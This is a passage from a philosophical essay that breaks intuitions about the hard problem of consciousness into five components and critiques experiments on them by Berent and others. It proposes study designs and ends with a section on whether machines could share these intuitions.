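A dualist such as Chalmers, who thinks that laws of nature link experience to the brain, would also expect Mary's experience to show up on a scan. *Are You a Closet Dualist?* (Berent and Sansiveri, 2025) distinguishes everyday dualism from the philosophers' version and notes that no philosopher in the debate doubts that consciousness is linked to the brain. The philosophers disagree about whether it is anything more than brain activity, and the question about scans can't settle that. Berent acknowledges that her test of the ontological account relies on assumptions Chalmers never made.

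The word "transformative" creates another problem. Losing a leg transforms a person's life and obviously changes their body, but nobody finds it mysterious how an amputation could do this. Berent's experiments measure how much difference people think the experience would make to Mary. They don't measure the gap intuition, because Berent didn't ask whether Mary's science had left anything unexplained.

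A reviewer suggested that seeing color for the first time may simply seem a bigger or more emotional change than taking a course in physics. Berent replied that the third and fourth experiments didn't compare perception with knowledge and still found the same pattern. But those experiments compared a rose that Mary sees with one she doesn't notice, which is also a difference between a big event and a small one. If people expect bigger events to leave bigger traces in the brain, the two ratings will be correlated even if essentialism plays no part.

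The fourth experiment comes closest to testing for a shared cause, because the same 56 people also judged which mental traits would appear in an exact copy of someone's body and which would persist in the afterlife. Half the traits were thoughts or knowledge, and half were things like sensations and emotions. How transformative people found Mary's experience correlated with whether they expected traits like sensations and emotions in the copied body (0.32), but not significantly with what they expected in the afterlife (0.16 for both kinds of trait).

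In *Consciousness isn't "hard"*, her 2024 commentary on the experiments, Berent describes this as a link between stronger dualism and a stronger reaction to Mary. That description is generous, because a thorough physicalist would also expect a copied body to see and feel. A better measure of dualism would be how differently each person treats thoughts and sensations. The weak correlation with the afterlife answers isn't good evidence against a shared cause either, because with 56 people the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4. Participants also had to assume that there is an afterlife, so their answers show which parts of the mind they think would survive, but not whether they expect any part to survive. A programming error also left out the trait "seeing objects with one's eyes", which was perhaps the most relevant to Mary.

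### Opposite answers from the same person

Berent (2023), in *How to Tell a Dualist?*, used the same two situations to ask why people seem to be dualists in some tasks and not in others. If thoughts seem bodiless, people should expect them to survive death but be less confident that a copied body would have them. Participants rated thoughts, such as knowing good from bad, as more likely than sensations, actions and emotions to continue in the afterlife, but not as more likely to appear in the copied body.

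Participants also thought that traits they might consider inborn were more likely to survive death, which dualism couldn't explain. In Berent's *How to tell a dualist?* (Cognitive Science Society), they thought that knowing the difference between living and lifeless things was more likely to survive than knowing the difference between Paris and London. In a second experiment, people judged sensations, actions and emotions to be more innate than thoughts. So dualism and essentialism can lead to opposite judgments about the same trait. Anger seems bodily, which makes it seem less likely to survive death, but it also seems inborn and therefore part of who the person really is, which makes it seem more likely to survive.

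Berent compares the two biases to wanting coffee that is both cheap and good. Two people can share both preferences and still go to different cafés, because one cares more about price and the other about taste. Likewise, one person can treat the dead as minds without bodies at one time and leave food out for them at another, depending on which bias is stronger.

This account of mixed feelings is plausible but rather too easy to fit to the data. If participants say that thoughts persist after death, dualism explains it, and if they say that hunger does, essentialism explains it. To make the account testable, Berent would have to say in advance which bias will be stronger in a given task, or strengthen one of them and predict how the answers will change. Some of the results about copied bodies also have a simpler explanation. Some participants may have pictured something like a clone, which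 starts life without the original's education and so wouldn't know Paris from London. They could have said that the copy would lack this knowledge without being dualists.

Berent applies the same idea to zombies. She argues that the zombie story leads people to compare consciousness with a whole body, and any mental state seems ethereal next to a body. In Mary's story, she argues, people compare seeing with knowing, which makes seeing seem physical. Since consciousness is the same in both stories, she concludes that people's changing intuitions can't be reliable evidence about what it is.

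Neither of Berent's papers on the hard problem tested what people think about zombies, so the contrast rests on data about Mary and an argument about zombies. Berent says that the zombie case alone leaves her explanation and the ontological one in a stalemate. The two answers are also compatible, because a person can think that seeing red for the first time would change Mary's brain and that one can coherently imagine the same brain change without any experience. To show that the intuition itself shifts, a researcher would have to ask the same question about both stories, such as whether the experience is anything more than the brain activity.

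### Do physicalists have dualist reflexes?

A bias that nearly everyone shares could still be hard to find in surveys if people suppress it. Berent and Sansiveri looked for hidden dualism with a quick sorting task. Each screen showed two labels, such as "mind" and "airy", and a word such as "belief", "smoke" or "leg". Participants pressed one key if the word fitted either label and another if it fitted neither. If people associate minds with airy things, they should be faster and more accurate when "mind" appears with "airy" than when it appears with "solid".

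In the first two experiments, with 32 students each, the labels were "object" and "stuff" (water, sand, snow, mud). People did better when "body" appeared with "object", but the pairing made no difference for "mind", whether the mental words were about knowledge or emotions. In the third, with another 32 students, people did better when "body" appeared with "solid" and "mind" with "airy". The last two experiments, with 60 and 80 people, had the same result and added questionnaires about the mind and the afterlife. Berent and Sansiveri separately analyzed people who leaned towards physicalism on both questionnaires, 16 in one experiment and 28 in the other. Both groups were more accurate when "mind" appeared with "airy", but only the larger group was faster.

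Berent and Sansiveri call the 16 "staunch" physicalists, but the group's average score on the mind-body questionnaire was 2.65, where 1 is the most physicalist answer possible and 3 is neutral. The larger group averaged 2.77, and both groups rejected the afterlife only moderately. The experiments show that people who lean towards physicalism make the association, but they provide little evidence about people who are sure of it.

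People may associate "airy" with abstract words in general, not just mental ones. The mental words in the "airy" experiments were "knowledge", "belief", "idea" and "opinion", all abstract, while the body words named things one can touch. Nonmental abstract words such as "inflation" and "Tuesday" might also go better with "airy" than with "solid", but the experiments didn't test such words. The mental words also didn't include "pain" or "red", so the task measured something quite far from the hard problem.

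Scientists sometimes write like dualists too. In *Me & My Brain*, Mudrik and Maoz find neuroscientists treating a person and their brain as two separate subjects, as in "my brain knew before I did". Such phrases may reflect a dualist intuition, or they may just be convenient.

Cruz and Mata (2026) provide better evidence of a connection with experience in *Love is in the soul, math is in the brain*. They found that the more a psychological phenomenon involves first-person experience, the more people attribute it to the soul or spirit and the less to the brain. For phenomena such as falling in love, quick answers leaned more towards the soul and slow answers more towards the brain, but speed made no such difference for things like reading a map. Both correlations and an experiment showed that people thought science could better explain phenomena with a basis in the brain.

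This is the best evidence so far that dualism and doubts about scientific explanation are connected, and it fits Papineau's view that the dualism comes first. It also fits the survey in *Lay perspectives on the physical and non-physical nature of consciousness*, in which people who believed in an immortal soul tended to give less physicalist answers about consciousness. But people who say that science can't explain love may mean that scientists will never get the evidence, and people can call love a matter of the soul without expecting it to survive death.

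The results are also a problem for any account that gives the intuitions a single source. Cruz and Mata's participants placed love in the soul and reading a map in the brain. Berent's participants treated emotions as bodily and knowledge as bodiless, which is nearly the reverse. Perhaps the word "soul" makes people think of what matters most in life, while a question about copying a body makes them think of organs. "Intuitive dualism" seems to cover at least two ways of dividing the mind. If so, researchers who name it as the shared cause need to say which one they mean.

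### Why don't beliefs seem mysterious?

Chalmers looks for causes in how people keep track of their own minds. He expects several of his candidates to work together and doesn't think any one is enough. He doesn't sort them by these five components, but it is fairly clear which intuitions each could help explain.

| Candidate | Would help explain | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Introspective models: a mind keeps a simplified record of its own states | Why people report inner states at all | Why any of the five intuitions arises |
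| Phenomenal concepts: people have special concepts for experiences they notice in themselves | Ineffability, and why Mary has to see red | Intrinsicness and survival |
| Independent roles: nothing in the concept of a brain state leads to the concept of an experience, or back | The gap and zombie conceivability | Ineffability, intrinsicness and survival |
| Primitive qualities: the mind labels its sensory states with simple qualities | Intrinsicness, ineffability and part of the gap | Survival |

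Thomas Nagel suggested that people imagine a brain by picturing it from outside, but imagine a pain by putting themselves in the sufferer's place. Because these acts of imagination are independent, people can imagine the brain without the pain, which makes a zombie seem conceivable.

In some versions of the phenomenal-concepts explanation, people pick out an experience just by recognizing it or by thinking "this state". That would explain why they struggle to describe it to anyone who hasn't had it. But Chalmers points out that people can also recognize a type of cactus without finding cacti metaphysically puzzling, and that "this state" conveys nothing about what the state is like.

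He tests most of his candidates by asking whether they would apply equally to beliefs. Someone who believes that Canberra is in Australia can report the belief without inferring it from anything else, and can't observe the brain processes behind it. The concept of belief is also independent of concepts of neurons. Yet people find it much easier to accept that a brain could have a belief about Canberra than that it could feel pain. So a feature that beliefs and experiences share can't be what makes experiences mysterious.

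This counts against the first three rows of the table as complete explanations, but the fourth does better. Chalmers compares the fourth explanation to color vision. It's useful to see at a glance that two tomatoes are alike, but the visual system has no access to the chemistry that makes them alike, so it can represent both as having the same simple quality, red. A mind might label its own sensory states in the same way, and the labels would seem irreducible because nothing in them refers to neurons. Beliefs don't need such labels, because a mind can tell them apart by their contents, such as that the cat is on the mat.

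One weakness is that many philosophers deny that introspection presents any such extra quality. They say that when people examine their experience of a green leaf, they find only the green of the leaf and their awareness of it. Chalmers suggests that the mind might then represent this awareness, a complicated relation between brain and leaf, as a single basic relation. A system of labels also doesn't explain why, as Chalmers notes, people accept fairly easily that colors aren't really in objects but strongly resist the idea that pain isn't really in the mind.

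Belief is also a difficult case for Berent. In her experiments, knowledge and belief are the states that seem least bodily. If mental states were puzzling because they seemed bodiless, a belief about Canberra should puzzle people more than the sight of a rose. Essentialism may explain why seeing the rose matters more to Mary, but an experience can matter a great deal without being puzzling.

Beliefs seem unmysterious to Chalmers, but researchers should check whether ordinary people agree. They could ask people whether a complete account of the brain would explain why someone believes that Canberra is in Australia, and compare the answers with those about pain.

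None of the four candidates explains why people would expect the dead to go on thinking. At most, independent roles explain why people can imagine a mind without a body. So if Chalmers is broadly right about the other intuitions, survival dualism probably has another cause, such as religious teaching or the habit of thinking about absent relatives.

### A study that could decide

Researchers would have to measure all five intuitions in the same people to find out whether the intuitions share a cause. They would also need two quite different methods for each intuition, because otherwise people who tend to agree with everything, or who dislike strange stories, would produce correlations that have nothing to do with consciousness.

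| Component | Direct question | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Survival dualism | Which abilities does a dead woman still have, if any? Include feeling pain and tasting food | Continue a story set the day after a death; coders note whether the dead person thinks, feels or has a body |
| Gap intuition | Would a complete physical account still leave it unexplained why pain hurts? Ask the same about water and belief | List the questions that a perfect science of pain, and of digestion, would leave open |
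| Zombie conceivability | Does a plainly worded story about a copy without experience make sense? Include a control story that contradicts itself | Retell the story and explain what, if anything, is wrong with it |
| Ineffability intuition | Could any description convey a new smell to someone who has never smelled it? | Write a description of the smell, then estimate how much of it a reader would know after unlimited questions |
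| Intrinsicness intuition | Could the smell stay the same if its causes and effects changed? | Read about two people who sort and react to colors identically, and say whether anything could still differ |

This gives ten scores per person and 45 correlations between pairs of scores. Five are between two measures of the same component, 20 are between different components measured by the same method, and 20 are between different components measured by different methods.

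If the five intuitions are distinct, the first five correlations should be clearly higher than the rest. If the intuitions all express one underlying attitude, the last 20 should be nearly as high as the first five. If only the correlations within a method are high, the researchers have mostly measured how people respond to that kind of task.

The samples would have to be much larger than Berent's. With 56 people, the margin of error on a weak correlation is about 0.26, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 1,500 people in each culture. The researchers should also repeat the measures a few weeks later to estimate their reliability, because unreliable measures make correlations look weaker than they are. The expected correlation is the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. If the true correlation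 is 0.8 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the expected correlation is only 0.4.

The researchers should choose cultures that separate the suspected causes. One community might have strong traditions about ancestors but little formal religion, and another might speak a language with many words for smells, like Jahai. Before comparing averages, the researchers would have to check that each question means the same thing in every language. They could also compare groups that seem to differ in dualism. *Research shows idea that mind and body are separate is natural* (Hibbert, 2022) describes a study by Berent and colleagues in which autistic people were more likely to see mind and body as one. *Women are more likely to perceive the mind as separate* (Northeastern University) describes another of Berent's studies, with 240 participants, in which men separated the two less than women did. Berent links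 both findings to differences in how readily people work out what others are thinking. If this kind of dualism is the shared cause, autistic people and men should also be less inclined to feel a gap or to find zombies conceivable.

After the first round of measurements, the researchers would randomly assign people to one of several treatments and measure all five intuitions again. One group would train with smells, one would read about a funeral instead of a hospital death, and one would read evidence that feelings depend on the brain. A control group would do something unrelated. If all five intuitions come from a conviction that the mind is distinct from the brain, the evidence about the brain should weaken all of them in the people it persuades. Giving children simpler versions of the tasks would show whether the intuitions appear at the same age or years apart.

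A mixed result seems more likely than either extreme. The gap intuition and zombie conceivability could easily rise and fall together, since both depend on how people think about brains and experiences. Survival dualism might change with the funeral story but hardly at all with anything else. Ineffability is the hardest to predict, because the smell training might change some people's answers just by giving them words for smells.

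## Which intuitions does a claim of universality need?

Chalmers describes the meta-problem in terms of what "we" think about consciousness. Sytsma and Ozdemir doubt that this "we" includes most people. The dispute is hard to settle partly because calling an intuition universal could mean at least four things.

### Four claims

The table states the four claims for the gap intuition, but they apply equally to the other components.

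| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Everyone judges that physical facts leave experience unexplained | One person who understands the question and sincerely says no |
| Everyone is disposed to judge this, though some override the disposition | People who say no and show no independent sign of an inclination to say yes |
| Most people judge this | Representative samples in which half or fewer say yes |
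| Everyone has mental machinery that produces this judgment under certain conditions | People who meet conditions stated in advance and still don't make the judgment |

Having a disposition is different from having the machinery to acquire it. A woman who speaks French but keeps quiet in a meeting is overriding a disposition to speak it. A newborn doesn't have that disposition yet, but would acquire it by growing up in France. French is not universal, even though nearly every newborn has the machinery to learn it.

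If everyone makes the judgment, the other three claims are true too, but otherwise some can be true while others are false. For example, most people might feel the gap because their culture taught them to, without any special mechanism. Or everyone might have the mechanism, but few people ever meet the conditions that trigger it.

In the 2020 survey of philosophers reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023), about 16% called zombies inconceivable, which refutes the claim that everyone finds them conceivable. No survey could prove that everyone makes the judgment for any component. If researchers asked 300 randomly chosen people about the gap and nobody denied it, as many as 1% of the population might still do so (the usual 95% limit is about three divided by the sample size). A few denials in a large survey wouldn't refute universality, since some people tick the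 wrong box, so researchers would need to ask the deniers to explain their answers.

An intuition can also appear in every culture without every person having it. In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe argues that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly similar across groups. In one study he cites, participants in all four cultures tested tended to deny that a person has knowledge when their well-founded belief is true only by luck. Such a tendency is compatible with many exceptions, and Knobe points out that a single result can show both that groups differ and that they share a pattern. In Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, Stich and Machery disagree with him about how much intuitions vary, citing 90 studies with more than 75,000 participants.

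Another of Knobe's examples is a good model for testing a claim about machinery. Researchers told children aged three to five about Andy, who brings home a frog. He knows this will please his friend Janine (or, in another version, upset her), but he doesn't care either way. Most three-year-olds couldn't understand that he doesn't care, even when told so directly. Four-year-olds could, and they already tended to say that Andy upset Janine on purpose but didn't please her on purpose, as adults do in similar cases. The researchers used a separate question to check whether each child understood the story, so they could have found children who understood it but didn't make the adult judgment. Someone who thinks that everyone feels the gap once they grasp the idea of felt pain should likewise have a way to test that grasp without asking about the gap.

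### When is an overridden intuition untestable?

The blogger behind SelfAwarePatterns thinks that explaining the brain's functions will explain experience. In the comments on *Regular people* (2020), the blogger describes having "probably" once felt that there had to be more, but says the feeling "disappeared long ago" in the face of the evidence. If this is accurate, the blogger has lost the intuition rather than overriding it. Someone who thinks that everyone has the disposition must say that the blogger still has it.

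To test whether convinced physicalists are overriding a gap or dualist intuition about experience, researchers could ask them to judge as fast as possible whether statements such as "Pain is brain activity", "A memory is brain activity" and "Water is H2O" are true. If they are overriding such an intuition, they should be slower or less accurate with the statement about pain than with the other two. The statement about memory is a control, because some people may hesitate over any claim about the brain.

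A claim about everyone requires a result for each person, not just an average delay. An average delay of 100 milliseconds could mean that everyone was slightly slower with pain, or that half the participants were 200 milliseconds slower and the other half no slower. Each participant would therefore have to judge many such statements, preferably on more than one day.

Suppose a third of the physicalists reliably show no delay. A defender of the universal disposition could reasonably object that the test is too crude and propose a better one. But if the defender says these people override the intuition so skillfully that it leaves no trace, the claim becomes untestable. A physicalist could equally claim that everyone who reports a gap finds it obvious that pain is brain activity, but overrides this intuition so skillfully that it never shows.

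Claims about machinery can become untestable too, if their conditions are vague. A reader of the same blog argues that survey answers given without preparation matter less than whether people find the stories about Mary, zombies and inverted colors convincing once they have thought about them. That condition is reasonable as long as "thought about them" doesn't mean "thought until they were convinced". The blog's author asks whether people who are convinced have gained an insight or just picked up an idea that is popular among philosophers.

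Researchers could randomly give some people the story about Mary and others an equally well-written argument that the gap will close, and question everyone before they read, just after and a few months later. If both texts changed people's views equally and both effects faded, that would suggest ordinary persuasion. If the story about Mary had a much larger and more lasting effect in many cultures, that would be some evidence that it draws on something people already have.

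### What Chalmers claims

Closer To Truth's *Meta-Problem of Consciousness* reports that 39 colleagues responded to Chalmers's 2018 paper and quotes his estimate that about a quarter of the commentaries asked whether intuitions about consciousness are universal, widespread or culturally local. One of his three papers in reply, *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?* (2020), addresses this question.

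Chalmers defines problem intuitions in that paper as dispositions, so a person can have one without ever stating it, and a survey answer is only evidence about the disposition. His definition also refers to several judgments, and the answer to the question in the title could differ for each.

Chalmers's 2018 paper is clearer about which of the four claims he accepts. He denies that everyone makes the judgments, and he doesn't commit to a universal disposition. His working assumption is that the intuitions are widely shared, "or at least that they have a widely shared basis". The first half is close to the claim about most people, and the second is close to the claim about machinery.

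Because of the "or at least", his position could survive a survey in which only 30% of people felt the gap. He would have to give up the first half of the claim but could keep the second, because he expects culture, language and theory sometimes to overwhelm the shared basis. He says he would be delighted to see cross-cultural, developmental and historical research that tests the assumption. But such research can count against a shared basis only if someone first says when the basis should produce the intuition. For example, someone might predict that the intuition will appear in cultures with no tradition of separating soul from body, or in children soon after they learn that other people can't feel their pain.

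### Irvine's argument

The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine, who doesn't think there is a genuine hard problem, argues in *Explaining variation within the meta-problem* that researchers should take the possibility of exceptions seriously from the start. She grants that there is very little evidence either way. Her argument is about what would follow if some people simply lacked the intuitions:

1. The leading explanations of problem intuitions appeal to basic features of the mind, such as how people perceive colors and how they keep track of their own mental states.
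2. All cognitively typical people presumably share these features.
3. So if the features make the intuitions inevitable, people without the intuitions must perceive or introspect in a radically different way.
4. That is unlikely, and proposing it just to save the theory would be ad hoc.
5. It is therefore better to explain the intuitions by something shallower that naturally varies from person to person.

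Andy Clark, Karl Friston and Sam Wilkinson, as quoted by Closer To Truth, propose an explanation of the kind she has in mind. In their account, the brain makes layers of guesses about the world and treats some of the middle layers as especially certain. Advanced thinkers then represent these guesses as irreducibly special and become puzzled by them. If every human brain works this way, the proposal needs a further explanation for anyone advanced enough to be puzzled who isn't.

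Irvine notes that Chalmers often criticizes such explanations for failing to show that the intuitions are inevitable. He also thinks that if the intuitions are not universal, a full solution should explain why. These demands conflict, because a mechanism that made the intuitions inevitable would allow no exceptions.

She thinks realists face the same difficulty. Chalmers says a realist should expect the nature of consciousness, or of its basis, to explain people's judgments about consciousness. The most attractive version of realism makes consciousness a main cause of the intuitions, since otherwise their truth would seem to be luck. But if it is mainly the feeling of pain that convinces people that physics can't explain pain, it is hard to see how anyone could feel pain and not be convinced. A realist could give consciousness a smaller role to allow for exceptions, but that would weaken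 the connection that made the explanation attractive.

Irvine concludes that illusionists can explain variation more easily, because they don't need the intuitions to follow from the real properties of consciousness. She describes this as far from a knock-down argument, and it helps only some illusionists. Frankish suggests that the appearance of a simple, intrinsic feeling may be built into human psychology, and exceptions to a built-in illusion are as hard to explain as exceptions to a built-in insight. Irvine's argument therefore counts against any explanation that treats the intuitions as built in, whether realist or illusionist.

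### Can shared machinery give different answers?

Irvine discusses François Kammerer's objection that if shallow factors produce the intuitions, people should switch back and forth over a lifetime, but some people keep them no matter how many illusionist arguments they hear. Irvine replies that "shallow" means only that a factor varies across the population. Styles of thinking, long-held values, academic loyalties and biased choices of what to read all vary, but can be very hard to change. Similarly, native languages differ across the world, but people rarely lose theirs.

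Defenders of deep machinery can also reply that the machinery needs a trigger. Every human eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, but most people notice it only when they close one eye and look at a test card. Someone who has never noticed theirs doesn't have a different kind of eye. If problem intuitions are similar, people without them may just never have looked in the right way. This reply weakens step 3 of Irvine's argument, but defenders who make it accept part of her conclusion, because they attribute the difference between people to the trigger. If they are right, almost everyone who looks in the right way should have the intuitions, just as almost everyone who uses the test card correctly notices the blind spot. Philosophers haven't found a comparable test for the gap, and people such as Irvine have spent years looking.

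Mørch's *The Phenomenal Powers View and the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* provides material for a realist reply, although she didn't write it to answer Irvine. She argues that experiences have effects because of how they feel. Pain makes people try to avoid it because it feels bad, unless another motive interferes. Someone in a dentist's chair may stay put to avoid a worse toothache later, but this doesn't show that their pain lacks the power to make people pull away.

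She suggests that experience might produce beliefs in a similar way. When a person attends to an experience of red, the experience makes them believe that it exists and has a particular quality, unless another belief interferes, such as the conviction that illusionism must be true. Combined with typical beliefs about physical things, this would explain much of why people have problem intuitions. She adds in a footnote that turning attention inward may be a sophisticated ability that only humans have, which would explain why animals presumably feel pain but don't have problem intuitions.

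So a realist can say that consciousness is a main cause of the intuitions but produces them only under certain conditions. People may differ in how they attend, in what else they believe and, perhaps most importantly, in how they think of the physical world. Galen Strawson, also quoted by Closer To Truth, argues that people who think consciousness can't be physical overestimate how much they know about the physical. Someone who shared his view could attend to a pain as carefully as anyone and still not conclude that it is non-physical.

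The reply allows for exceptions, but it has two weaknesses. Mørch admits that the power of experience to produce beliefs is less clear than the power of pain to make people avoid it, partly because nobody has a precise account of inward attention. The claim about conditions also becomes untestable if "interfering beliefs" include any belief that leads a person to deny the intuition.

Separating the components suggests a better compromise. Everyone's introspection might present pain as simple and intrinsic, for the deep reasons that Frankish or Chalmers proposes, while only some people judge that no physical account could explain it. The intrinsicness intuition would then be nearly universal, while the gap intuition would vary with education, religion and temperament. Irvine treats problem intuitions mostly as a group, so she doesn't consider this combination. Researchers could test it by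 asking people who firmly deny the gap whether a pain could feel the same if its causes and effects were different. If most of them said no, that would count against the proposal.

Irvine also points out that people may have the same intuition but give it different weight. One person may feel that pain must be more than brain activity and take that feeling seriously, while another has the same feeling but dismisses it, as people dismiss the feeling that the sun moves. A realist who thinks the intuition is accurate needs to explain why the second person dismissed it, and an illusionist needs to explain why the first took an illusion so seriously. Both people would give the same answer to a survey that asks only whether they have the intuition.

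### Five intuitions at 80%

Suppose surveys find each of the five intuitions in 80% of people. We couldn't tell from those figures how many people have all five, so we couldn't conclude that 80% of people find consciousness puzzling in the philosophers' sense.

| How the intuitions are distributed | People with all five | People with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The same 80% of people have all of them | 80% | 80% |
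| A shared cause makes them tend to go together | 55% | 98.5% |
| They are independent | 33% | 99.97% |
| Everyone lacks exactly one | 0% | 100% |

In the bottom row, a fifth of the population lacks survival dualism, a different fifth lacks the gap intuition, and so on, until everyone is missing one. The figure for independent intuitions is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33. The row with a shared cause is one example, in which 70% of people have some underlying conviction and a 95% chance of having each intuition, while the other 30% have a 45% chance of each.

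In every row, people have four of the five intuitions on average, so a scale that adds up the answers would give the same average for all four populations. Distinguishing the populations requires looking at individual people's answers.

If a share p of people have each of n intuitions, the share who have all of them is at least 1 − n(1 − p), or zero if that is negative. For example, if 80% of people have each of two intuitions, at least 60% must have both. With five intuitions, more than 90% of people would have to have each one to guarantee that a majority had all five.

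Nearly everyone could have some problem intuition even if nobody has all of them. Someone who claims that hard-problem intuitions are universal needs to say whether they mean that everyone has one particular intuition, at least one, or the whole set.

### Which argument needs which component?

Philosophers and psychologists appeal to shared intuitions to support quite different conclusions. The table lists five arguments, the component each depends on, and the kind of universality each needs.

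| Argument | Component | Universality needed |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are natural dualists, who expect minds to outlast bodies | Survival dualism | Everyone has the disposition, or at least the machinery |
| Introspection contains a built-in illusion | Intrinsicness, and in some versions ineffability | Everyone has the machinery |
| Most people see that explaining functions leaves something out, so a theory should take this seriously | Gap intuition | Most people make the judgment |
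| Consciousness itself causes people's intuitions about it | Whichever intuition the theory takes to be accurate, usually gap or intrinsicness | Everyone conscious has the machinery |
| Zombies are conceivable, so physicalism is false | Zombie conceivability | None |

The argument for natural dualism is about how people think, and the afterlife studies are the right kind of evidence for it, though they give it only mixed support. But some people use "natural dualism" to mean that everyone naturally takes experience to be non-physical. None of the afterlife studies measured this judgment about experience.

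Illusionism doesn't strictly need universality, because an illusion that people learned from philosophy lectures would still be an illusion. Universality matters to the further claim that the illusion is built in, and the relevant evidence is how experience seems to people who have never studied it. Explanations based on lost information make a similar claim about ineffability, since everyone's reports lose information. Neither claim depends on how many people believe in an afterlife.

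Chalmers, for example, makes the realist appeal to what most people think in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997). In a passage quoted in a comment on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, he grants that his arguments take consciousness for granted, in a sense distinct from functions such as discrimination and report, and that Dennett presumably disputes this. He adds that in informal surveys a large majority "(even at Tufts!)", where Dennett taught, thought that something more than functions needs explaining. According to the same blog, Frankish and Peter Carruthers find that students don't feel the problem intuitively until they have learned the philosophical arguments. Neither observation comes from a systematic study, and the wording of the question may have influenced the answers.

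Even a proper survey wouldn't extend this argument to realism, since a person can believe that experience exists without feeling a gap. Chalmers's surveys could support the narrower claim that others share his starting point. Showing that realism itself is common sense would require evidence that people believe they have phenomenal experiences, and that belief isn't one of the five components.

The argument that consciousness causes the intuitions faces another difficulty. White argues in *The Hard Problem Isn’t Getting Any Easier* that each main view can explain why someone says that consciousness is puzzling. A dualist can say that the person has noticed something non-physical. A physicalist realist can say that the person has a conscious brain state but is misled about its nature by the concepts they use to think about it. Someone who denies that consciousness exists can say that the person's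 introspection misrepresents the brain. White thinks nobody can tell which explanation is right without already taking a side on the hard problem. If White is right, universal reports of a gap wouldn't help realists, because their opponents could explain those reports too.

White is convincing about any single report, but the pattern of reports across people could still rule out particular theories. If some people who introspect carefully report no gap, that counts against any theory on which careful introspection always produces the intuition, whether the theory treats the intuition as an insight or an illusion. Such reports wouldn't favor either realism or illusionism in general.

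On Chalmers's strict standard, the zombie argument depends on whether a zombie can be coherently imagined, not on how many people agree that it can. A survey is relevant only if someone offers the intuition's popularity as a reason to trust it.

### Using one component as evidence for another

The commonest mistake is to treat belief in an afterlife as evidence that people feel an explanatory gap. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

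1. Most people say that a dead grandmother still loves her grandson.
2. So most people are intuitive dualists.
3. So most people think that physical processes can't explain experience.

The argument uses "dualist" in two senses. In step 2 it has to mean someone who expects part of the mind to continue without the body. Step 3 follows only if it means someone who thinks experience is more than anything the brain does, and perhaps not even then, since a dualist may think that laws linking brain and soul explain experience. Even if everyone expected to survive death, the share of people who felt the gap could be anywhere from none to all.

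Chalmers himself comes close to this mistake. Early in the 2018 paper, he says that ordinary people readily express puzzlement about brains and consciousness, then mentions the large body of data on "intuitive dualist" judgments. A few pages later he says, more accurately, that this research is mostly about the self and not about consciousness as such.

If two intuitions are linked, one is some evidence for the other, but often not much. Suppose researchers found that 50% of people who believe in an afterlife feel the gap, compared with 30% of people who don't. In a country where 95% believe, about 49% of people would feel the gap. In a country where only 21% believe, about 34% would. A 74-point difference in belief would produce only a 15-point difference in the gap intuition, and researchers would have to ask the same people about both to calculate even that.

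The mistake can also make an intuition look rarer than it is. Few people denied experience to a "duplicate", and Fischer and Sytsma take this as a reason to think the hard problem doesn't come from common sense. But most people could feel the gap even if few can imagine a zombie.

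## Which intuitions would a machine have to share?

In his first serious article on consciousness, from 1987, Chalmers argued that nearly every intelligent machine would call itself conscious and find consciousness puzzling. He concluded that a convincing theory must allow machines to be conscious. "Puzzling" can mean different things for a machine, as it can for a person. A machine might be unable to describe its own states but see no reason why physics couldn't explain them, or it might expect to outlast its hardware without finding anything about experience strange.

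He was more careful in 2018, when he said that a system with a model of its own states need not have problem intuitions. So an intelligent machine could lack them, depending on how it works.

### Asking without assuming consciousness

Chalmers thinks a belief about pain depends partly on pain itself, so a machine with no experiences couldn't have quite the belief that a person has. We would then have to settle whether the machine is conscious before asking whether it shares the intuition. To avoid this, he proposes explaining everything about the intuition except the fact that it concerns consciousness. This leaves judgments such as "I have special knowledge of X, and X is hard to explain in physical terms". He calls these quasi-phenomenal judgments and thinks even zombies might make them.

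If zombies could make claims about consciousness, a machine that makes them isn't thereby proven to be conscious. This is compatible with the 1987 argument, since Chalmers thinks that zombies are possible but that the laws of nature rule them out in our world.

Each of the five components has a neutral version that a machine could hold about itself.

| Component | Neutral version |
|---|---|
| Survival dualism | Part of me would continue even if someone destroyed my hardware and every copy of my program |
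| Gap intuition | A complete account of how I work would leave X unexplained |
| Zombie conceivability | A coherent story could describe an exact physical copy of me without X |
| Ineffability intuition | No description could convey X to a system that has never had it |
| Intrinsicness intuition | X could stay the same if its causes, effects and relations changed |

The first row mentions copies because software is routinely moved to new hardware. A program that expects to continue running on another computer is describing a backup, which has nothing to do with dualism. A machine could also have these intuitions only about people. For example, it might judge that no account of the brain could explain human pain, but deny that it feels pain itself.

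In *Disillusioned*, Balog accepts that someone might state the intuitions without mentioning experience, but denies that anyone could fully explain them that way. She imagines a person who likes all carnations except bright red ones and who thinks, when offered a bright red one, "I don't want this carnation in my house." The thought doesn't mention color, but an explanation that left out color would wrongly predict that the person would refuse pink carnations too. Similarly, "X is hard to explain" doesn't mention experience, but Balog thinks that people are puzzled in this way only about experience, so an explanation that left it out would wrongly predict that they would be puzzled in the same way about other things.

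Balog supports this with imaginary "yogis", who have concepts that let them pick out some of their brain states directly, just by being in them. People's concepts of pain work in almost exactly the same way, except that the yogis' brain states aren't experiences. Balog thinks the yogis wouldn't be puzzled and would admit that they have no idea what these states are. If she is right, only experience can explain why people are puzzled and yogis aren't.

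Balog's claim about yogis is a prediction, because nobody has observed one. Engineers might be able to build something similar, such as a machine that recognizes some of its own states but has no information about how they work. If it concluded, without having read any philosophy, that no physical account could capture those states, that would be evidence against Balog, though she could reply that the machine must be conscious. If it reported only that it didn't know what the states were, her prediction would be more plausible.

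François Kammerer suggested to Balog that scientists could describe the intuitions as brain processes and explain those. She agrees that this is possible in principle, but thinks it would explain nerve activity and not why people so naturally make the judgments. By the same reasoning, an engineer who traced every computation behind a machine's answer wouldn't have explained a judgment. But even if Balog is right, a machine without experience could make the neutral judgment, though not for the same reason as a person.

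### Copying, reasoning, and reasoning as people do

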